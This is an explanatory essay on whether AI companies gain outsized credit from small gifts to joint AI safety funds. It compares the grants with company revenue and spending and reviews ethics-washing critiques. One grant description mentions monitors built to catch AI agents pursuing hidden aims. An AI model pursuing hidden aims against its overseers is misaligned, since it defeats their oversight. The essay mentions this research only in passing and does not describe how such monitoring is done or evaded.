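# Do AI developers gain outsized credit from small contributions to joint safety funds?

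## What the joint funds are and who pays into them

A joint safety fund pools money from several contributors, usually a mix of companies, governments and philanthropists, and an administrator grants it to outside researchers for work on AI safety. Some contributors are AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which build or finance the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers' publicly known contributions are a few million dollars each, a small sum compared with what the same companies spend on building AI. The question is whether a developer gains more public standing and government goodwill than its contribution warrants. Defenders of the funds say the money supports independent research that nobody else would have funded.

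A company could gain from such a gift in three ways. Reputational credit is a better opinion of the company among the public, the press, customers, recruits or the bodies that rate companies. Policy credit is goodwill, access or lighter treatment from lawmakers and officials. A company can get one without the other. For example, a job applicant may think better of a company for its grants while a regulator ignores them. Legitimacy, which is broader and harder to measure, is the general belief that a company is entitled to go on doing what it does and that governments should consult it on the rules.

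### AI safety research outside the companies

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour nobody intended. Much of it is testing. Researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. They also do red teaming, in which they attack a system to find its weak points. Alignment research concerns how the systems themselves behave. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, described the aim in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. It added that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones.

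Developers do much of this work themselves. Some of it needs the newest models and a great deal of computing power, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage. OpenAI still argued for paying outsiders in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026). It said that companies have no particular edge in exploratory and theoretical work, and that today's dominant methods may fail to scale, in which case the field will need people who were already pursuing other ideas. OpenAI was explaining its own gift, but its arguments can be judged on their merits. The reason to use outside testers is simpler, since a company evaluating its own product has a stake in the result.

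Some of the grants fund outsiders whose work is far from what a company usually does. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are using money from the fund that the Institute runs to apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a training run will produce.

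### From gift to grant

Contributors pay into the fund or pledge to do so. An administrator, which may be a government body, a non-profit or an industry association, then publishes a call for proposals that lists the topics and grant sizes. Researchers apply, reviewers choose among the proposals, and the successful applicants do the work and publish it.

The first round of the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's fund, took a little under seven months. The Institute's *How to apply* gives 30 July 2025 as the opening date, 10 September as the deadline and 17 September as the date for first responses to applicants. Shortlisted applicants worked with Institute staff on their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. The Institute announced the grants in February 2026.

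Companies can give credits for their services as well as money. Cloud credits let researchers run experiments on a company's machines for free, and other credits let them use its AI models. The stated value of the credits may be the price the company would have charged, which can be higher than its cost of providing the service. A million pounds in credits is therefore not the same contribution as a million pounds in cash, even where a press release adds them together.

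### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of advanced AI. In October 2023 the Forum announced its first executive director and a new fund in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The four companies and four philanthropic donors had together committed over $10 million to the fund. The philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.

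The Forum did not break the total down by giver. An even split of $10 million among eight givers would be $1.25 million each, but the Forum has published nothing to suggest the split was even. The companies may have paid most of the money or a small part of it.

The Forum meant the fund mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques for potentially dangerous capabilities. It chose the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, to administer the fund, with an advisory committee of independent experts, people from AI companies and people with grant-making experience. The first grants, which the Forum described in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), went to researchers whom the fund had invited. Grantees could study only models that developers had already deployed, and the fund would publish the results on its website.

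Open calls followed, the last of which closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was shutting down, and the Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, took over management of the fund they had given to.

The second round came in December 2025. The Forum reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 recipients had received more than $5 million, roughly half of the original sum. The recipients included Apollo Research, for monitors that catch AI agents pursuing hidden aims, and SecureBio, for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The Forum intends to spend the rest on narrowly scoped projects. In August 2026, almost three years after the launch, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed the fund's size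 as "$10 million+" and the same eight donors, with Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, in place of Schmidt himself. The Forum has not announced any further contributions.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, two months after the AI Safety Fund, OpenAI launched a programme under its own name. *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Academic groups, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half compute and research funding.

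OpenAI did not publish its own share of the $10 million. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, another of Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, while OpenAI handled the publicity and administration. The commenter cited no document, so the claim is weak evidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI listed as a contributor to the programme, thanked Schmidt for his support in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), a post on his site For Our Posterity, but gave no figure. If the commenter was right, OpenAI paid half or less of the cost of a programme that carried its name.

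### The Alignment Project

The larger of the two main joint funds is the UK government's Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, as the government announced in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The public money came from bodies including the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Schmidt Sciences and other private backers also joined, as did two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

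AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. The government did not say whether the £15 million launch total included them; if it did, as much as a third of that total was computing time. The government did not state an amount for Anthropic, though Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, supplied a statement of support for the announcement.

In February 2026 the total rose to over £27 million. The UK government announced the increase under the headline *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million). Microsoft shared the headline, but the size of its gift is not public. The government mentioned only "additional support from Microsoft and others". The AI Security Institute counted £12 million of new money in all, so OpenAI gave a little under half of the increase and about a fifth of the whole fund. The remaining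 £6.4 million or so came from Microsoft and unspecified other donors. New partners that month also included Australia's AI Safety Institute, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer OpenAI's grant. OpenAI said the grant allowed the Institute to support more of the proposals that had already passed review, and that it neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one.

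The Institute's page, *The Alignment Project*, lists sixteen backers, including the Institute itself. Four are companies. Google, a contributor to the AI Safety Fund, is not listed, although a researcher at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sits on the project's advisory board.

### What each company gave

For nine corporate contributions across the three programmes, the givers and administrators have published two amounts, and one of those is an upper limit.

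| Fund | Launched | Total | Corporate giver | Company's amount | Cash or credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | More than $10 million | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| | | | Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| | | | Microsoft | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| | | | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
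| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15 million at launch; over £27 million in February 2026 | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| | | | Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million | Cloud credits |
| | | | OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Cash grant |
| | | | Microsoft | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Missing figures limit how well we can judge whether a company's credit matches its contribution. OpenAI's £5.6 million can be compared with the company's spending or with the attention it received. Neither comparison is possible for Anthropic, which is named as a supporter of both main funds, because the amounts it gave are unpublished. Those amounts were not necessarily small, since philanthropic donors to the same funds also have no published figures. But a company can be listed as a funder on equal terms with one that gave many times as much.

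### Since February 2026

The UK government said in February that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer, and in March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still listed that plan. By 13 August the Institute had replaced it with a notice that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason. According to the same page, over £27 million is going out in the first round. If the total is exactly £27 million, that would be the entire fund, and a second round would need new contributions from the companies or somebody else.

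Developers made several other safety-related commitments in the autumn of 2026, but none appears to have created another joint safety fund. The closest was the AI Biosecurity Lab, a British institution for detecting and monitoring biological threats, which the UK government announced in October. Bloomberg's Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with AI model credits. Reid gives the sums in euros; Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* gives them in pounds, as £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits. At face value, the credits would be worth more than seven times the whole Alignment Project. However, the government presented the lab as an institution with its own scientists, not as a fund that outside researchers could apply to. The two companies' separate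 shares of the credits are not public.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body, but its purpose is to set safety standards without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Other money has come from individual companies. In November OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children, on terms that leave the researchers in control of their conclusions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund inside the company, subject to its stockholders' approval. It gave the effect of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

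## How the contributions compare with spending on AI development

The comparison starts with OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, the only corporate gift to these funds with a published cash amount. Dividing the grant by a year of the company's revenue or spending gives a percentage, and multiplying that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the time the company takes to earn or spend the same sum. At $20 billion a year, the grant equals 0.0375% of annual revenue or spending, or about 3.3 hours' worth.

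The ideal yearly figure for this comparison would be capabilities spending, meaning what a company spends on making its AI systems more capable, including chips, data centres, training and research staff. Company accounts use other categories, such as revenue, research and development (R&D) and capital spending, so any ratio relies on a substitute.

### OpenAI's grant against its own accounts

The $20 billion is roughly the annualized revenue that OpenAI's finance chief gave for 2025. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above the year's actual revenue.

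Better figures came out in June 2026, when Zitron (2026) reported on OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He said the Financial Times had independently verified them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, summarised the newspaper's report that OpenAI spent $34 billion against $13 billion of revenue. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) added that R&D spending was $19.18 billion and that monthly revenue was nearly $2 billion by the end of the year, or about $24 billion annualized.

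| Yardstick for OpenAI, 2025 | Amount | $7.5 million as a share | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $34 billion | 0.022% | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Annualized revenue, from the last months of the year | $24 billion | 0.031% | 2 hours 44 minutes |
| Annualized revenue, as OpenAI gave it | $20 billion | 0.038% | 3 hours 17 minutes |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | 0.039% | 3 hours 26 minutes |
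| Revenue for the whole year | $13.07 billion | 0.057% | 5 hours 2 minutes |

The highest ratio is about two and a half times the lowest, a small spread given how different the five measures are. By every measure, the grant equals between two and five hours of the company's activity.

R&D is probably the best denominator of the five. The grant pays for research, so using R&D compares research funding with research spending, and it leaves out most of the cost of serving ChatGPT's users and selling to them. R&D also seems to be mainly the cost of building models, since $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, presumably for computing power. It presumably includes OpenAI's own safety research too, so it isn't all capabilities spending. Excluding that research would make the ratio a little higher.

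Corporate giving is often compared with profit, but that comparison doesn't work for OpenAI, which spent about $21 billion more than it earned. Investors covered that gap and $19 billion of R&D in the same year, which weakens the argument that a company losing so much money has no surplus to give away.

The grant was a single payment, whereas revenue and R&D spending recur every year, so dividing the grant by one year's revenue overstates the company's annual giving. OpenAI's shares of the AI Safety Fund and the Superalignment Fast Grants are unpublished, but even if it had paid every dollar of both, which it certainly did not, its total would be about $27.5 million. That is about 0.16% of its $16.77 billion revenue for 2024 and 2025, the two full years between the first gifts and the latest one. The amount OpenAI is known to have paid is 0.045% of that revenue.

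### The AI Safety Fund against capital spending

After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion for the year in capital spending, which is money for long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The AI Safety Fund's $10 million is 0.0014% of that, or a little over seven minutes of spending at that rate.

The companies have since revised their spending plans, but the ratio has barely changed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their forecasts, put the total at $720–740 billion at the end of October, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gave the same range. The fund equals 7.3 minutes of spending at the low end of that range and 7.1 minutes at the high end.

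The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is weak in several ways.

The donors committed the money in October 2023, and capital spending has grown enormously since, so comparing the fund with later spending makes the contributions look smaller. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026, $210 billion, was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That implies they spent about $250 billion in 2024, or the equivalent of the fund every 21 minutes. The fund would presumably equal more minutes of spending in 2023.

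Only two of the four big spenders, Google and Microsoft, helped found the fund. Anthropic and OpenAI also helped found it, and the other two big spenders are Amazon and Meta. Google and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $365–375 billion in 2026, so the fund equals about 14 minutes of that spending.

Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending to the denominator would count some of the same machines twice. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing power. Some of the computing costs that OpenAI and Anthropic report are therefore rent on data centres already counted in the larger companies' capital spending.

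Much of the money also has little to do with making AI more capable. The Turkish finance site Hisse.net, in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, described spending on cloud computing for customers, on Meta's social media services, and on buildings, power supply, cooling and networks. Some of those buildings house AI training, so it would also be wrong to exclude them all. None of these sources gives the share that goes to developing AI models. As a test, if only a tenth of Google's and Microsoft's capital spending went to model development, that would be about $37 billion, and the fund would equal 0.027% of it, or 2 hours and 22 minutes of spending at that rate.

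The ratios above overstate the companies' contributions because philanthropists paid part of the $10 million. If the companies paid half, every ratio halves. The launch statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*, called the money "initial funding" and said the Forum expected more from other partners. Spread over the three years since the launch, the $10 million comes to only about $3.3 million a year from all eight donors together.

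The seven-minute figure is therefore a bad measure of what the four founders gave up, because it uses the wrong year and two of the wrong companies. Better estimates still come to minutes or a few hours.

Capital spending is a more useful comparison for Microsoft's unpublished gift to the Alignment Project, because we can work out an upper limit for the gift. Microsoft and other donors added about £6.4 million in February 2026. If all of it came from Microsoft, the gift would have been about $8.6 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. That is 0.005% of the $170 billion in capital spending that Microsoft plans this year, or about 27 minutes' worth.

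Amazon's cloud credits, worth up to £5 million (about $6.7 million), are better compared with its cloud sales than with its spending. If Amazon valued the credits at its normal prices, both figures use the same prices. Its cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relayed a Financial Times report. At that rate, the business sells $6.7 million of services in about 19 minutes.

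### Anthropic and the moving denominator

A true ratio can't be calculated without the amounts that Anthropic gave. But the accounts in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, ahead of a stock-market listing, illustrate how much the choice of year can matter.

If the AI Safety Fund's eight donors had split it evenly, which is only an example, each would have given $1.25 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, the year the fund began. The gift would have been 3% of that, or eleven days of revenue. It would be 0.027% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, or under two and a half hours. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.286 billion, and at that rate Anthropic takes in $1.25 million every 20 minutes.

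So the same gift looks generous or trivial depending on which year's figures it is compared with. The fair comparison is surely with the year the company gave the money. A critic who divides a 2023 donation by 2026 revenue is complaining that the company has not given again since it grew rich. That may be reasonable, but it is a different complaint from saying the original gift was small.

Comparing a contribution with revenue also makes it look larger when a young company runs mostly on investors' money. Anthropic's operating loss in 2023 was $551 million, so it spent about $592 million. The hypothetical gift would have been 0.2% of that spending, compared with 3% of revenue.

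The gap between contributions and development spending has kept widening. Tom's Hardware estimated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or close to $1.4 million an hour. If Anthropic had given the Alignment Project as much as OpenAI did, the gift would have paid for five and a half hours of this computing.

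### What the ratios leave out

A defender of the companies would also count their other spending on safety, the largest part of which is probably internal research. OpenAI wrote in its grant announcement that it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research, but it gave no figure.

A count of published papers can partly substitute for spending figures. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better ways of using human feedback in training, and 24% were on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's inner workings in understandable terms. The count shows that the companies were doing real work, but it can't be converted into dollars, since one paper may take a few weeks of one person's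 time and another a great deal of computing power. It also leaves out research the companies chose not to publish.

The study also shows why even a disclosed safety budget would be hard to interpret. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues concluded that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, so a company could count the same project as either.

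Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI spent 1% of its 2025 R&D budget on safety. That would be $192 million, more than 25 times its grant to the Alignment Project. The defender would be right that the grant badly understates the company's effort. But the grant would then be a very small part of that effort and a poor reason to think well of the company, and any credit OpenAI deserves for its internal work should be based on that work instead.

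Some safety costs are not recorded as safety spending. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Because Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast, such a delay could easily cost more than all the joint safety funds combined, although the company may also have gained from avoiding an accident.

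AI developers also contribute credits for using their models. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are each contributing £100 million in credits to the lab. At face value, OpenAI's credits are worth nearly 18 times its grant to the Alignment Project.

The credits may cost Anthropic much less than their face value. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to run Claude for its customers. If the lab's use costs about as much to serve as a paying customer's, £100 million of credits costs Anthropic some £15 million. But Anthropic said in its prospectus that customers want more computing power than it has. If so, it could have sold the capacity the lab uses, and the cost is closer to the full £100 million. The true cost therefore depends on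 how short of capacity Anthropic is when the lab uses the credits.

Free access is even harder to count. Tom's Hardware put the cost of free use of Claude at no more than $640 million for the half-year, but that covers everyone who uses it without paying, so it doesn't measure support for safety researchers.

Anthropic's other commitments are larger but less related to safety funding. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported a $200 million commitment to work with governments on the economic effects of AI, about 27 times OpenAI's grant. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion cited in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, those shares would be worth about $48 billion, far more than any other gift in this section, but the example Anthropic gave of their use was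 jobs, not safety research.

### The same money from the fund's side

OpenAI's £5.6 million grant was a large addition to the Alignment Project. It makes up about 21% of the fund's £27 million, and it added 37% to the £15 million the fund had at launch.

The first round funded 60 projects, so the average grant was about £450,000 if the round used the whole fund. At that average, OpenAI's money covered about 12 projects. OpenAI said projects usually receive £50,000 to £1 million, so its contribution could fund five of the largest or more than a hundred of the smallest. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, leaving 41 shortlisted proposals without a grant.

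A contribution can be 0.04% of the donor's research budget and still make up a fifth of the fund because the fund is so small. The Alignment Project's total of £27 million from governments, philanthropists and companies is about $36 million, which OpenAI spent on R&D every 16 or 17 hours in 2025. From December 2026, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers of computing power, about $3.1 billion a month, or $36 million every eight and a half hours.

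A contribution's share of the fund is a guide to how much the money matters to researchers, and its share of the company's budget is a guide to how much the company gave up. A company that supplies much of a fund with a small part of its budget gets a good deal if it is credited according to its share of the fund.

### Ratios that both sides could accept

OpenAI's gifts to joint safety funds equal 0.02% to 0.04% of its total spending or R&D spending, and 0.06% of its audited revenue for the year. Counting the two earlier programmes as well raises the ratio to 0.16% at most. A fair range is therefore about 0.02% to 0.16%, with 0.04% as the best single figure. The ratio reaches about 0.7% only if one adds the biosecurity credits at full face value and ignores the growth in R&D since 2025.

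Critics should replace the seven-minute comparison with one that uses only Google's and Microsoft's capital spending. The whole AI Safety Fund is about 0.003% of that spending. Defenders can fairly object that most of the spending is not for developing AI. If only a tenth of it is, an assumption generous to the companies, the figure rises to about 0.03%. Both figures slightly overstate the companies' share, since philanthropists paid part of the fund. Anthropic has not published what it gave, so its ratio could be anywhere from negligible to respectable for a start-up.

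## The charge that companies buy legitimacy cheaply

Critics think a company that gives a few hours of revenue to a safety fund earns much more goodwill than the gift warrants, and that companies use the extra goodwill to avoid regulation. This is usually called ethics-washing. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, uses the term to mean adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and escape rules that would require real concessions. Safety-washing is the same charge made about safety work.

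The best-known versions of the argument date from 2019 to 2021, when technology companies were paying for research on AI ethics, mostly on problems such as biased software. The AI Safety Fund opened in 2023, so applying the argument to joint safety funds is an extension of it. At its strongest, it has five steps:

1. Academics and charities have a credibility that companies lack when the question is whether the companies' own products do harm.
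2. A company that pays for their work, or appears beside them, acquires some of that credibility.
3. Outsiders notice that the company takes part and don't ask how much it paid.
4. The company uses its better standing to resist binding rules.
5. The public loses more from the missing rules than it gains from the research.

None of the critics discussed here defends all five, and they support some steps much better than others.

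### Borrowed credibility

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, give the most detailed account of how company money reaches academics. Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School compared technology companies with tobacco companies. They list four benefits tobacco companies gained by funding universities: a socially responsible image, influence over what universities did, influence over what scientists studied, and a supply of friendly academics. They then looked for the same benefits in the technology industry, in which they included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

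Part of their evidence is a count of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. The number rises to 32 if one also counts company-funded doctorates and past jobs, including internships.

The count shows that such ties were common at four elite universities, but not that companies singled out people who might criticise them. Among professors working on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding had taken company money, also 58%. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that the companies' general interest in AI might explain much of the pattern.

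The evidence that a company gains credibility by association comes mainly from *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, a 2019 article in The Intercept by Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group. Much of the article concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and which universities and charities later joined. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that replaced cash bail with algorithms estimating a defendant's risk. The draft treated the problem as one that better data and testing could fix, although Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts shouldn't use such algorithms at all.

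One of the colleagues wrote in an email that the presence of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union served "a legitimating function", because no non-profit had any power in the Partnership. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership weakened what his group tried to say. The staff did add a line noting that many experts opposed detaining anyone on a score alone. Ochigame thought that was an easy concession, since none of the big member companies sold such tools to courts. The human rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

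This is first-hand evidence, but only one insider's account of one organisation. Green records that some readers thought Ochigame had oversimplified by leaving out the scholars and activists who used AI ethics to expose harms. Others, including the scholar Safiya Noble, endorsed the article.

Outsiders in a joint safety fund receive grants rather than join as members, as they do in the Partnership, and they don't sign statements with the companies. But a company named as a funder of the Alignment Project appears beside a government institute and, through the grants, beside economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. That association probably has some value even if none of those people ever mentions the company.

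In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, now at the Signal Foundation, argues that recent advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control. Universities that want to study AI therefore depend on these companies even without grants, which gives the companies influence over them. Cloud credits, such as Amazon's contribution to the Alignment Project, fit this description better than cash does, because researchers have to use Amazon's credits at Amazon.

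### Small sums and binding rules

Ochigame comes closest to the third step, asking how five corporations, "using only a small fraction of their budgets", came to shape so much academic work so quickly. Abdalla and Abdalla, by contrast, complain that the companies were pumping "vast sums of money" into ethics. Both can be right, because a small fraction of a company's budget can be a large sum compared with a researcher's budget.

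But the two complaints call for different remedies. If companies pay too little for the credit they get, they should pay more, but larger gifts would worsen the second problem, researchers' dependence on company money. Abdalla and Abdalla make the second complaint and want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies.

None of these critics tested whether outsiders ignore how much companies give. Ochigame inferred it from the companies' great influence and small spending. Experiments on whether amounts matter are better evidence, and a later section covers them. The funds' publicity is consistent with the claim, since most of it names donors without amounts.

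The critics say much more about the fourth step. Ochigame divides the possible policies on a technology into three kinds: no legal rules, moderate rules that don't seriously reduce profits, and strict rules that curb or ban its use. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third, and research on making a technology fairer gives them an alternative to a ban. In Ochigame's example, facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied for a law requiring tests for bias, most notably in Washington state, while campaigners elsewhere wanted bans.

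Any standing the companies had bought didn't stop the city councils of San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, from banning the technology in 2019, in the middle of the boom in corporate ethics funding that Ochigame describes. That standing may have mattered more in state and national legislatures, where most of the lobbying happens, but Ochigame doesn't show that it did.

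The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, made the same accusation. Green says the group had 52 members, four of them ethicists. Metzinger's job was to propose "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow, and industry representatives had them removed. *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (Times Higher Education, April 2019) reported his view that companies were funding academic ethics to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation. His experience on the group is good evidence that companies resisted strict rules, but weaker evidence that their research grants helped them do so, because they got their way by having seats on the group.

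Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, also holds that people use the word "ethics" to support self-regulation and hands-off government. But she thinks critics can make the opposite mistake, becoming so suspicious of corporate ethics that they dismiss ethics itself. A critic of joint safety funds could make a similar mistake by treating all funded safety research as publicity.

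### When the public would lose

The fifth step compares two amounts, and none of the critics tries to estimate either. To show that the public loses on balance, they would need to establish that p × V is greater than R, where p is the amount by which the credit from the gift lowers the chance of getting a binding rule, V is the value of that rule, and R is the value of the funded research to the public.

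Suppose OpenAI's £5.6 million gift bought research worth £5.6 million, and a good safety law would be worth £1 billion. Then the public loses if the gift lowers the chance of the law by more than 0.56 percentage points. If the research is worth ten times its cost, the threshold rises to 5.6 points.

The argument is hard to dismiss because, in the invented figures, the gift is so small that even a slight effect on the law outweighs it. It is also hard to prove, since nobody could detect a half-point change in the chance of a law, let alone trace it to one grant. Because companies lobby directly too, the calculation should count only the extra effect of the grant. If the proposed law is a bad one, V is negative and delaying it helps the public.

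### From ethics to safety

OpenAI's public language helps explain why the charge has moved from ethics to safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted key terms in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word, and most of those used it once. In 2024 the website's articles mentioned "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. OpenAI's research publications used "ethics" more often, in 31 of 180.

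Wilfley and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion that they found significant ethics-washing. OpenAI rarely uses the word "ethics", so it can hardly be using it as cover, and "safety" is the ordinary name for the work its researchers do. The study does establish that OpenAI presents itself to the public mainly as concerned with safety, so any reputational credit it gains from responsible-sounding research will come mostly from safety research.

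In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Daniela Tafani applies the older charge to one part of this research, "value alignment", which means giving AI systems human values. She argues that until artificial general intelligence exists, such work can only be ethics-washing, a distraction that helps companies avoid legal regulation. In her view, it replaces costly problems of injustice with science fiction.

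Tafani's argument depends on whether the danger is real. If alignment is a made-up problem, the Alignment Project wastes its money and makes its donors look better than they should. If the problem is real, the research has value, and the remaining question is how much credit the donors deserve. Someone who worries about advanced AI can therefore reject Tafani's argument and still accept Ochigame's.

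### The tobacco industry's research council

Abdalla and Abdalla's main precedent is the American cigarette companies. In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for the public, published an article on the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. The companies privately accepted the evidence. In 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. In it they promised to cooperate closely with those responsible for protecting public health.

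As part of that promise, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. John Hill, who ran the public relations firm behind the campaign, had persuaded the chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The sugar industry had already created a research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

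The council paid independent scientists, and distinguished scientists advised it. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, or about $50,000 a paper. That spending would average about $4 million a year over 32 years, in dollars worth several times today's, compared with about $3.3 million a year for the AI Safety Fund.

Abdalla and Abdalla say the council undoubtedly paid for a considerable amount of good research, some of it on the basic biology of cancer. But most of its money went to work unrelated to its stated subject, the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They looked for studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

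The companies then used the grants as evidence of good character. In a 1986 statement, the council cited its spending and its papers, and added that eminent scientists still thought the questions about smoking and health unresolved. At a cigarette maker's 1990 product liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received council grants. Abdalla and Abdalla, who take their account of the trial from an earlier article, don't say whether the list influenced the jurors.

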